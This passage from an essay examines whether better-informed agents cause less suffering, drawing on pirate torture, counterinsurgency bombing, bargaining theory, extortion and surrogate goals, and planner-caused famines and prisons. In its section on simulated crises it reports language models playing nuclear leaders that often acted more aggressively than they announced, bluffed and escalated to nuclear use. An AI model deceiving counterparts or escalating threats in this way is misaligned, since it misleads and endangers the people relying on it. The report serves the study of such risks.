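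This explanation fits the mutilation better than it fits the murder of the crew. If pirates kill everyone aboard for what the captain did, a sailor who obeys them has no assurance of safety. Pirates could also torture people because of a mistaken belief. Earlier raiders roasted a woman on a baking stone because they wrongly believed she had money.

Leeson calls his history "unavoidably conjectural", since pirates rarely recorded their reasons, and accepts that some tortured people for entertainment. *The Buccaneers of America(n University)* (2009), a blog post about his book on pirates, argues that the evidence contradicts his analysis of torture. His theory is hard to refute with single stories, because he can explain a cruel act as a warning and a kind one as a reward. A stronger test would be to compare how often pirates tortured captives who had cooperated with how often they tortured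 those who had not. Leeson gives examples of both cruelty and mercy but does not give these rates.

### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

Recent wars provide better evidence, because researchers have found cases in which something close to chance decided which civilians suffered.

Russian forces in Chechnya practised what they called harassment and interdiction. Siroky and Dzutsati describe it as firing artillery on random days, at random intervals and for varying lengths of time, without any sign of enemy movement. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) used this shelling to compare how the number of insurgent attacks changed in villages that the Russians shelled between 2000 and 2005 and in similar villages that they did not shell over the same period.

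Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell by 24% after shelling, relative to the comparison villages. Most earlier research had concluded the opposite, that such violence creates new grievances and drives people to the rebels.

Research on the Vietnam War points the other way. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, used the American military's five-point ratings of who controlled each hamlet at several dates. Americans were more likely to bomb hamlets where the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, were already strong, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would confuse existing insurgent control with an effect of the bombing. To help correct for this, the researchers matched bombed hamlets with similar ones that were not bombed. They found that bombing civilians shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

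Dell and Querubin (2018) found an even closer comparison. American planners used a computer program that gave each hamlet a security score and rounded it to a whole number. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were nearly identical, but the program graded them 2 and 3, and planners sent more air strikes against the one with the lower grade. Chance largely determined which side of the cutoff such hamlets fell on.

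Bombing strengthened the insurgency. Compared with no bombing, an average amount of bombing raised the chance that a Viet Cong guerrilla squad was active in a hamlet by about 27 percentage points, and the chance of an insurgent attack by about 9 percentage points. It also weakened local government and made people less likely to take part in non-communist civic life.

Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of a military boundary between the US Marines, who lived in villages and supported development projects, and the Army, which relied on heavy firepower and missions to find and destroy insurgents. The Army's approach seems to have led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the American and South Vietnamese governments. This comparison is less secure than the first because the two services may have differed in other ways.

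The amount of violence may matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II* reports work by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov, who studied 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, then checked the pattern against data from 71 other countries. He found that a government is worst off when it uses enough repression to anger people but not enough to reach the level at which rebels can no longer escalate. This evidence is broader than Lyall's but weaker at showing cause, because governments choose where and when to use more force.

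### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Insurgents have little reason to attack a village they already control, so a fall in attacks can mean that the government is winning or that it has lost. Rebels may also have moved their attacks elsewhere, and if they moved them to the villages Lyall used for comparison, his method would exaggerate the benefit of shelling. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because in Vietnam both attacks and insurgent control increased.

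Violence deters people only if their own behaviour affects whether they suffer it. Suppose villagers have a 5% chance of dying in a bombardment whether or not they help the rebels. The bombing then gives them no reason to avoid the rebels. If the rebels can offer places in shelters, joining them might cut the risk to 3%, and the bombing becomes a reason to join. If the government can instead identify helpers and punish only them, helpers might face a 5% risk and everyone else close to none. Siroky and Dzutsati report that scholars generally consider such selective violence more effective.

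By this reasoning, random shelling should not have deterred anybody in Chechnya. It might still have reduced attacks by killing fighters, destroying their supplies or leading villagers to keep rebels away. In that case the shelling worked partly as brute force and only partly as an example to others.

A medieval city was easier to coerce than a modern village because its rulers could surrender on everyone's behalf, and the army outside could see whether they had. A villager who secretly refuses to feed guerrillas looks much like one who feeds them, so he cannot easily earn safety by complying. Pirates had a similar difficulty, since they could tell whether a ship had fired on them more easily than whether its crew had hidden valuables.

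The formula also leaves out people who are neither victims nor intended targets. Cruelty frightens some of them and makes others join the other side. In Afghanistan, insurgent violence increased over the long run in places where international forces had killed civilians. Colonial governors sent warships after pirates who had become notorious. Outrage in Europe helped end Leopold's rule in the Congo, but only after he had made a fortune. These reactions all add to k, but some come too late to affect whoever ordered the violence.

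### How much of this violence was a mistake

Optimists can draw support from Vietnam. The planners had computers, detailed records and a strong wish to win, but their bombing helped the enemy. Planners with the same aims who better understood the effects of bombing would have dropped fewer bombs on hamlets. To that extent, greater instrumental rationality lowers R, the share of past cruelty that better agents would repeat.

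But a ruler who learns that indiscriminate violence fails may switch to selective violence. Better surveillance would help him find the people who disobey, and he might then frighten the whole population by hurting a few of them. That would reduce the number of victims but give him no reason to treat each one less cruelly. Zhukov's result is even less reassuring, because it implies that a government using a moderate amount of violence could improve its position by using either much less or much more.

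The wars that researchers can study are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers need long conflicts with detailed records, and conflicts last longer when terror has failed to end them. Places that submitted at once, as Denmark did, have no later attacks to count. The evidence therefore supports the claim that bombing civilians is usually a mistake for an army fighting guerrillas, but it gives much weaker support to the same claim about exemplary cruelty in general.

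Benevolence would make more difference. In the worked example, the massacre brings the army a net gain of 7 and raises the captured city's loss from 25 to 100. If the army gave that extra loss of 75 a tenth of the weight it gives its own gains, it would spare the city. This assumes that nobody else benefits from the massacre. A benevolent ruler who shares Machiavelli's view of Pistoia may believe that a few terrible punishments will prevent many more deaths, and sometimes he may be right. Schelling thought that the atomic bombs of 1945 were meant mainly to shock Japan's surviving leaders, and he left open whether the bombs saved or wasted lives.

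Agents might also hurt fewer people without becoming kinder if their threats were so believable that nobody defied them. Whether better-informed agents would reach that point depends on how they bargain.

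## Whether better-informed agents would still carry out threats

Schelling noted that a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. In principle, bargainers who knew everything about each other would never have to carry one out, because they would threaten only targets who were going to give in. An executed threat therefore looks like the result of a misjudgement. On this hopeful view, agents who misjudge each other less will cause less suffering, even if they are no kinder.

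### Why rational parties still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon applied similar reasoning to states. He imagined two players dividing $100. They can go to war instead, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such deals exist whenever fighting is costly, the parties can divide the prize, and neither side likes gambling or fighting for its own sake. A war between rational states therefore needs a special explanation, and Fearon found two convincing ones.

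One is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose player A makes a single demand, and B must accept it or fight. A thinks there is an 80% chance that war would cost B $20, in which case B will settle for $30, and a 20% chance that it would cost B only $5, in which case B will insist on $45. If A demands $55, B always accepts. If A demands $70, A can expect

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62

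which is better than 55. A rational player therefore demands $70 and accepts a one in five chance of war.

Asking B doesn't help, because B would claim to be willing to fight whether or not it was true. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders expected some "blustering" from Russia and took little notice. A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops, but that can make war more likely. Sometimes revealing the truth would weaken a state's position. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how strong the Japanese army was, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

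Fearon's other explanation applies even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose the players must divide $100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. Each side has an even chance of winning a war now, but from next year A would win nine times in ten. After each side's $20 cost of fighting, war now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = $480 to each, so both would prefer ten years of equal shares. Next year, however, war will be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 20 = $70 to B, and A will have no reason to offer much more. Even if A gives B the whole $100 this year, B can expect only about $170 from peace, so B attacks now. A would gladly promise not to exploit its later strength, but nobody can enforce that promise.

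*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligent AI. Powell (2006) also treats disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, as commitment problems.

Better reasoning doesn't remove either problem, since a cleverer state still has secrets and still can't guarantee how it will act later. Fearon also set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought such cases very important in practice. Becoming more rational wouldn't give such leaders a reason to stop.

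### When a threat pays

Suppose a threat brings the threatener 10 if the target yields and costs 2 to carry out. The target refuses with probability q, and the threatener always does what it threatened. On average it gains

10 × (1 − q) − 2 × q = 10 − 12q

so threatening pays whenever q is below 5/6. If half of all targets refuse, the threatener gains 4 per threat and carries out half of them. If 80% refuse, it still gains 0.4 per threat while carrying out four in five. A rational agent may therefore accept frequent executed threats as a cost of getting what it wants.

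A selfish threatener gives no weight to the target's suffering. If torturing a million simulated people takes no more resources than torturing one, the threatener has no reason to choose the smaller threat, and the larger one may make the target less likely to refuse.

Mild benevolence makes threats less attractive without ruling them out. Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target yields and loses 2 if it carries out the threat, while the target loses 10 by yielding and 100 if the threat is carried out. If the threatener gives the target's losses a tenth of the weight of its own, it values success at 9 and carrying out the threat at −12. Making the threat is then still worthwhile when q, the probability of having to carry it out, is below 3/7. A threatener who gave the target's losses full weight would never make the threat.

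The calculation also assumes that the threatener will follow through, even though the target has already refused by then and carrying out the threat only wastes 2. The threatener has a reason to follow through if it needs to protect its reputation, as pirates did, or if it has committed itself beforehand. Machines may be better than people at making such commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that an AI system might hand a negotiation to another system whose fixed instructions the other side can inspect.

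### How better information changes the number of executed threats

Suppose a threatener faces 100 targets, and half of them would refuse. If it can't tell which, it threatens them all and carries out 50 threats. If it can predict their answers with 90% accuracy, it threatens only the 50 it expects to yield. It is wrong about five of them, so it carries out five threats instead of 50. With perfect predictions, it would carry out none.

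But suppose 90 of the 100 would refuse. Threatening them all would lose an average of 0.8 per threat, so an agent that can't tell them apart threatens nobody. If the agent can make predictions that are right nine times in ten, it identifies nine of the ten who would yield, but also mistakes nine of the 90 who would refuse for people who would yield. It threatens these 18, gains 9 × 10 − 9 × 2 = 72, and carries out nine threats, whereas without the predictions it would have carried out none.

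The hopeful argument therefore holds when information is perfect, but partial improvements in information can make things worse. Better prediction reduces the number of threats carried out where threats were already common, but it can lead to some being carried out where threatening had been unprofitable because most people refused.

### Refusing on principle

A threatener can only lose by threatening a target that is certain to refuse. Rational agents might therefore protect themselves by adopting a policy of never giving in. This policy removes the motive to threaten them only if the threatener can see it and has not already committed to the threat. A threatener that can't tell which targets will refuse may threaten them all. If it has already set up a machine to carry out the threat automatically, a target that refuses will suffer the harm anyway.

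Both sides therefore have a reason to commit first. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before finding out that the demands total 120%. A system could instead promise to back down if it discovers such a clash, but a rival that knows this can safely demand more, so each may prefer a commitment with no such exception.

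### Extorting people who care

In their Forethought essay on moral convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what happens if groups never come to agree. They are fairly hopeful about trade between such groups. For example, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay the majority to treat those minds well. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could undo much of the benefit of trade.

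Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. She couldn't extort anything in this way from someone indifferent to animals. Caring about suffering gives other people something to threaten, and it makes it harder to stick to a policy of refusing, because the animals would suffer for Bob's refusal.

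Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

Executed threats could do enormous damage even if they used only a small share of resources. Suppose each 1% of resources produces one unit of good, except for 1% that threateners use to produce suffering. If that 1% produces 100 units of bad, the total is 99 − 100 = −1. If it produces only one unit of bad, the total is 98, and the threats barely reduce it. The total therefore depends on how much intense suffering agents can create with a given amount of resources, and on how heavily that suffering weighs against happiness. Even if the total is positive, 1% of a vast civilisation's resources could be enough for a suffering risk.

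Moorhouse and MacAskill do not estimate how likely this is. They say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because spreading ideas about threats might encourage them. They doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. They still think people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice.

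### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to make executed threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first account a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent adopt an extra, otherwise meaningless goal as a "honeypot" for threats.

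*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that negotiates for him, and he makes it care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses, she burns $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

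Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, and the agent has to care by the right amount. If it cares too little, Alice will go back to threatening advertisements, and if it cares too much, Bob becomes easier to exploit. Even if the amount is exactly right, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to yield to the old threat, but that could backfire if Alice doesn't notice the new goal.

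Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. For example, if Alice secretly gets her advertising at half price, she will still prefer to threaten Bob with advertisements.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two threats alike. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Training a model on examples worked much better than just telling it to adopt the new goal. So did a method in which the model checked for a threat to burn money, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. This last method also changed the model's other behaviour least.

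The experiment tested only how the targets behaved, not whether a threatener would believe them and switch to the harmless threat. The models were also fairly old, and some had to be told not to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas.

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they began with. Another example is an agreement to renegotiate. Suppose two AI systems are bargaining over control of a successor. One demands 50% and the other demands 80%, and the second will set off a doomsday device if their demands conflict. They could keep the same demands but agree to compete for control without the device if those demands conflict. They don't need to agree on what division would be fair.

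The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several unsolved problems with this idea:

- **Choosing an improvement:** two agents may each prefer a different one, and so fail to adopt any.
- **Higher demands:** an agent that expects conflict to be less destructive may ask for more, so its rival may refuse to take part.
- **Other options:** an agreement can be better for everyone than the way they would have bargained by default, but an agent might do even better with some third strategy.
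- **Timing:** surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

It predicts that advanced AI systems will use such agreements by default, but warns that someone may rule them out by accident. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval, and a war might then leave no human to give that approval.

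These remedies would reduce the suffering from threats that are carried out without reducing extortion. In the earlier example, q stays the same and the threatener still gains 10 whenever a target yields. An agent that wanted its victim to suffer would also have no reason to accept a harmless substitute.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

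At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and at least one used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time, and the exceptions included actions more aggressive than announced as well as bluffs. Claude mostly did what it had announced at low stakes, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced.

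These threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. If 75% of targets refused in the earlier example, the threatener would still gain on average, but the losses from nuclear escalation can be far larger than a fifth of the prize.

Payne found that believable threats could speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, so credibility alone can't explain the escalation.

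GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in the scenario may have caused part of the difference. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, a feature that simulated accidents made GPT-5.2's already extreme action worse.

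*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of pressure between AI agents, found that some of the models tested almost always made conditional threats while others never did. Targets that refused mostly said the threats did not affect their decision.

Payne's games showed that models that reasoned well about threats often did not look for a settlement, but such games are much weaker evidence about how often future agents would carry out real threats. The models had learned from human writing about strategy, including Cold War arguments for using tactical nuclear weapons. They also played leaders with personalities that Payne had assigned, and in some scenarios they were told that their opportunity might not come again. Escalation in the games killed no one, and the models could lose only the game itself.

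## Mass suffering caused by planners who meant well

Slaveholders, conquerors and extortionists inflicted suffering because they gained from it, so any of them who cared enough about the victims would have stopped. But a planner who wants to help people can still harm them by misjudging a policy's effects. MacAskill's asymmetry in motives gives little reassurance if sincere attempts to do good can also kill millions.

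### China's Great Leap Forward

By the late 1950s the Chinese government controlled almost all of the country's food. It had merged family farms into collectives, banned private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. In late 1957 its leader, Mao Zedong, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise industrial and farm output rapidly. After each autumn harvest, officials took grain from the countryside to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and build up reserves.

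The planners assumed that harvests would keep growing, as they had almost every year since 1949. Instead, grain production per person fell by about 15% in 1959. The government blamed the weather, but it had also moved workers from farms into industry, and people in the collectives no longer earned more by working harder. The famine that followed lasted about three years. The demographer Ansley Coale estimated that it killed 16.5 million people, the demographer Judith Banister 30 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter 45 million.

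The smaller harvest alone doesn't explain these deaths. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that after officials took their share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had enough grain for about 2,330 calories per person per day. They estimated that people needed about 800 on average to stay alive, and 1,870 for heavy work and healthy growth. The 800 figure seems very low, and the official harvest figures may be too high, but the average supply exceeded even the higher threshold. Some places must therefore have had far too little grain while others had enough.

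Death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years. Officials had exaggerated the harvests, so Meng and colleagues estimated their actual size from the weather, the land and the number of people farming it. They also found that in counties with better growing conditions, fewer people born around the time of the famine were still alive in 1990.

Their explanation is that the government fixed in advance how much grain each region had to hand over, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five, and sets quotas that would give all three the same amount on average:

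| Tons of food (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Taken or supplied every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, both regions' harvests fall by a fifth. The country still grows 336 tons, more than the 300 it needs, but people starve in region A, which has the best land. A loses more tons than the other region because it grows more, and the quota stays the same.

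The planner in this example is benevolent, since it wants everyone to have an equal share. Meng and colleagues also showed, in an earlier version of their paper, that a planner trying to maximise total welfare under the same constraints would take too much from productive regions when harvests fell. But a planner that put survival first could take six tons less from A, leaving A with 100 tons and the city with 128. Fixed quotas need not kill anyone if the planner knows how far harvests can fall and leaves a margin for it.

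Meng and colleagues estimate that fixed quotas account for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. By that estimate, most of the deaths had other causes, such as provincial leaders taking extra grain to prove their zeal.

The government had trouble finding out what was happening. Local leaders sometimes exaggerated harvests to win promotion and sometimes understated them to keep grain for their villages. An honest report of a bad harvest could therefore look like hoarding, which the government campaigned against. A political purge in 1957 had also removed many of the statisticians who might have worked out the true figures. In July 1959, months before the worst of the famine, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders about food shortages. Many did not believe him, or blamed any shortage on lax enforcement of collective farming. The government did not respond systematically until the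 summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died.

### The campaign against sparrows

The Great Leap Forward included a campaign against four pests. The campaign targeted flies, mosquitoes and rats because they spread disease. Mao added sparrows after farmers complained that the birds ate grain.

The farmers were right that sparrows eat grain, and VoxDev, a website about research on economic development, comments that the reasoning was not irrational on its face. But sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70 to 80% of a fledgling's diet in spring and summer. A farmer can see a bird taking grain, but not the crops it saves from insects.

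*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists tried to stop Mao's campaign against sparrows. The biologist Zhu Xi pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered a plague of insects and had to import new birds. Zhu asked for more research before anybody acted. Mao went ahead, and in 1958 millions of people smashed nests and eggs and banged pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they died of exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

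Nobody had counted the sparrows in each county before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues estimated each county's suitability for sparrows from its climate, soil and other conditions. They then compared harvests in 610 rural counties before and after the campaign. Rice yields fell 5.3% more, and wheat yields 8.7% more, in counties that were one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows. Production of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, rose in these counties.

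Officials then made things worse by raising grain quotas in the counties where sparrows had been common, probably because they expected harvests to grow most there. Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields, and nearly two million deaths, to the loss of the sparrows. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between counties, because they depend on how well the suitability score reflects the number of birds killed. There are also no good records of insect outbreaks from those years.

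In November 1959 the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. The following March he took sparrows off the list of pests and replaced them with bedbugs. A vice premier was still announcing in 1960 that the campaign had been a clear success and that crop yields were rising.

### Solitary confinement as a cure

Eastern State Penitentiary opened in Philadelphia in 1829. The reformers behind it thought that criminals in ordinary jails corrupted one another, and that a prisoner left alone with a Bible, honest work and his own conscience would repent. According to The American Prospect, each man lived in a cell 12 feet long and 7 feet wide, lit by a small skylight, until the end of his sentence. Prisoners wore hoods whenever they left their cells. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A prison people wanted to visit* (2009) explains that the hoods kept them silent and also hid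 their faces, to protect them from being recognised as criminals after their release.

The reformers had not accounted for how badly people need company. Charles Dickens spent a day at the prison in 1842 and concluded that its designers had humane motives but "do not know what it is they are doing". He judged the slow damage to prisoners' minds far worse than any physical torture, and thought people tolerated it because it left no visible wounds and few victims cried out.

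Dickens met a prisoner who had spent six years alone and who covered his face with his hands when somebody mentioned his wife. An inspector who wrote down only the man's answers would have recorded his imprisonment as a success, because he then agreed with a visitor's suggestion that he was now resigned to his sentence and, when asked whether he was a better man, said he hoped so.

The staff had noticed that something was wrong. Solitary Watch's *Charles Dickens on Solitary Confinement* reproduces a conversation between Dickens and someone at the prison about men on their release. This person told him that some staggered as if drunk or had to lean against the fence, but "they clear off in course of time". Someone who already believes that a treatment works can easily mistake its damage for a passing side effect.

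A novelist's one-day visit to a prison is weak evidence of how many inmates went insane. But others were already arguing over whether the silence was driving prisoners insane, and by 1913, some seventy years after the visit, the administrators had abandoned constant solitary confinement.

### Forced villages in Tanzania

When Tanzania became independent in the early 1960s, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Julius Nyerere, its first president, told parliament in 1962 that the country could not provide schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors unless people moved into villages. He later added the socialist aim that farmers in *ujamaa* villages (roughly "familyhood" in Swahili) would work some of their land together, so that rich farmers did not end up employing poor ones.

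At first Nyerere wanted people to move gradually and by choice, and he wrote that nobody could create socialist communities by compulsion. Wanga (2025), in *Rereading Ujamaa, rethinking freedom*, argues that Nyerere took inspiration from what some villagers were already doing. But officials ordered one successful group of self-organised villages to grow tobacco, and when the villagers protested, the government banned their association in 1968.

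Few people elsewhere wanted to move. Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy*, a review of Leander Schneider's archival study, describes how a disappointed Nyerere came to blame the peasants for being stubborn and ignorant. In December 1973 he made living in villages compulsory. Police and militia put people on trucks, and in many places burned or pulled down their houses so they couldn't go back.

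Farmers had often scattered their homes and mixed their crops to suit the local soil and rainfall, but planners saw both practices as backward. Officials liked to put the new villages along main roads, where the villages were easy to supervise. About 60% of the villages stood on dry land unsuitable for permanent farming. Many people now lived too far from their fields to protect the crops from pests, and crowding helped cholera and cattle diseases spread. Food production fell, partly because of drought, and Nyerere remarked that the money spent on imported food could have bought every family a cow.

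The reports Nyerere received mostly gave numbers of people and villages. They showed about 2 million people living in villages in 1973, 9 million in 1975 and 13 million soon afterwards. One official recalled that he had planned to go slowly until he heard that another region had almost finished. Nyerere learned that houses had been burned and that some villages had no water. He condemned this but insisted that such cases were not typical.

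### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), argues that the worst disasters of this kind require four conditions:

1. The state simplifies society so that officials can measure and manage it, for example by putting scattered farmers into numbered houses in straight rows.
2. Its leaders have an uncritical faith that experts can redesign how people live, which Scott calls high modernism.
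3. The state is willing and able to impose the design by force.
4. Society is too weak to resist.

China and Tanzania met all four conditions to some degree. Scott writes about states, but a prison in a fairly free country can also meet the conditions, since its inmates live under constant supervision and cannot refuse a treatment. A democratic government may therefore protect most of its citizens from such plans but not the people it locks up.

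Scott's critics disagree about which condition matters most. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his list to blaming a wildfire on dry brush, drought, wind and an arsonist. The arsonist is authoritarian power, which the review argues Scott should have blamed first. Ethiopia's experience supports this criticism. From 1985 its military government moved people into planned villages much like Tanzania's, but used far more force, and Scott says the policy killed hundreds of thousands of people. He thinks Tanzania avoided anything so terrible because its government was weaker and less willing to use that much force, and because peasants could run away or quietly ignore orders.

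### How benevolent the planners were

Someone who expects better agents to be gentler can reply that these planners were not very benevolent, and for the Great Leap Forward this reply is strong. The government fed the cities at the countryside's expense, exported grain and punished people for hiding food. Meng and colleagues describe a policy of taking as much grain as possible while leaving peasants enough to keep working, which valued them for their labour. When Mao warned his party in 1957 against taking too much grain, his reason was that Stalin had turned Soviet peasants against their government that way. The sparrow campaign is a better example of good intentions, since better harvests and less disease would have helped almost everyone, but local officials also had careers to protect.

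Nyerere seems to have wanted a better life for Tanzania's peasants, but he also had other aims. *Building a Peaceful Nation*, a history of his early years in power, notes that new villages also helped secure the borders and establish the state's authority. Scott adds that officials carried out the parts of the programme that increased their own power and evaded those that would have reduced it, such as elected village councils. They largely spared some prosperous regions whose crops brought in foreign currency and whose people held many government posts.

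The three projects show that good will is not enough to prevent severe suffering, and that people can cause it while sincerely believing they are helping. They don't show that truly benevolent agents would cause suffering on the largest scale. Eastern State had the most clearly humane founders and did by far the least harm, while the Great Leap Forward had the least benevolent planners and killed the most people.

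Good will can even motivate coercion. A ruler who didn't care how peasants lived might have left them in their scattered homes, as long as they paid their taxes. A Tanzanian official explained the use of force by saying that the state had to act as a father and make sure people chose a better life. The reformers in Philadelphia likewise kept prisoners alone for years in the hope of saving them.

The three cases also don't show how often well-meant plans go wrong, because they are famous for having failed. China's death rate had been falling steadily in the years before 1958, partly because the same government improved public health.

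### Mistakes that better models would prevent

A more obvious reply is that future agents will understand the world much better. Some of the errors were simple mistakes about nature. An agent that knew what sparrows eat, how locusts breed and which soils dry out would not have killed the sparrows or put villages on land that could not support them.

Faster information would also have helped with the grain quotas. In the example with two regions and a city, a government that measured each harvest as it came in could divide the 336 tons equally, giving each place 112. Governments can now use satellites to estimate harvests within weeks, without asking local officials who have reasons to lie.

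Scott doubts that better information would have saved the Tanzanian plan. He argues that even with more time and technical skill, the state could not have gathered everything farmers knew about their own plots. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, connects this to the Austrian economists' old argument against central planning, that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among millions of people and no planner can collect it. This was a good argument against a few hundred officials who had a day to plan each village. It is weaker against an agent that could study every field separately and might see that it should leave many decisions to the farmers.

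But Zhu Xi had told the planners in China the crucial fact about sparrows, and their own Academy later sent the data. Peng Dehuai had told them about the food shortages. More knowledge would have helped only if the people in charge had been willing to use it.

### Mistakes that might remain

Greater intelligence does less to help a planner whose subordinates are afraid to tell the truth. Suppose a ruler thinks that a good and a bad harvest are equally likely. If officials report success after 90% of good harvests and 10% of bad ones, a report of success raises the probability of a good harvest to 90%. If frightened officials also report success after 80% of bad harvests, it raises the probability only to

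0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

A more rational ruler would realise that such a report is almost worthless, and might check the fields or keep more grain in reserve. But even the cleverest ruler cannot learn from the report what the officials left out. A more capable ruler can also inspire more fear, because better surveillance makes critics easier to find and people may hesitate to contradict somebody who is nearly always right.

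Planners can measure harvests, but it is much harder for them to find out how a policy feels to people who can't complain or who depend on the person asking, like the prisoner who told his visitors that he was resigned. Farm animals can't describe their lives at all. A better scientist might compare prisoners in solitary confinement with similar prisoners who had company, and find the damage within a few years. But someone first has to suspect that the treatment is harmful, and the reformers at Eastern State believed they had already found the humane alternative.

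A planner may also be wrong about what is good for people. Nyerere treated the peasants' refusal to move as evidence of the ignorance that the villages were supposed to cure, so more resistance only showed that they needed more help. Better models of soil and human behaviour would have let him build villages that worked and persuade more people to live in them, but he could not have learned from those models how much a family's wish to stay in its home should count. People disagree about whether further reflection would correct errors of this kind.

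The freedom to refuse a plan protects people even when the planner is mistaken. Fewer of them are harmed, and their refusals show the planner that something is wrong. Many of Tanzania's settlement schemes in the 1960s were voluntary, and most of them failed too, but people could stay away or go home. After 1973 they could not, and neither could China's peasants or the men in Philadelphia. The freedom to refuse does not protect animals or anyone else who has no way to use it.

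## Whether benevolence is discovered or depends on history

Britain abolished slavery in its colonies while slavery was still profitable there, so economics alone doesn't explain why Parliament acted. Perhaps people had thought about slavery carefully enough to see that it was wrong. If so, abolition is the best historical example of reflection making powerful people kinder, and other careful thinkers should reach similar conclusions. But opposition to slavery may instead have been a contingent value, meaning one that a society holds only because of how its history happened to go.

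### How the British movement began

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown asked in *Moral Capital* (2006) why a campaign against the British slave trade began in the late 1780s and not earlier. As Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the book, almost every moral and religious tradition had already described slavery as against nature, but people found reasons to enslave particular groups anyway. Earlier critics had attacked only particular practices, as the sixteenth-century friar Bartolomé de las Casas did when he challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans. Enslaved people had always escaped and rebelled, but nobody else had organised to end slavery everywhere.

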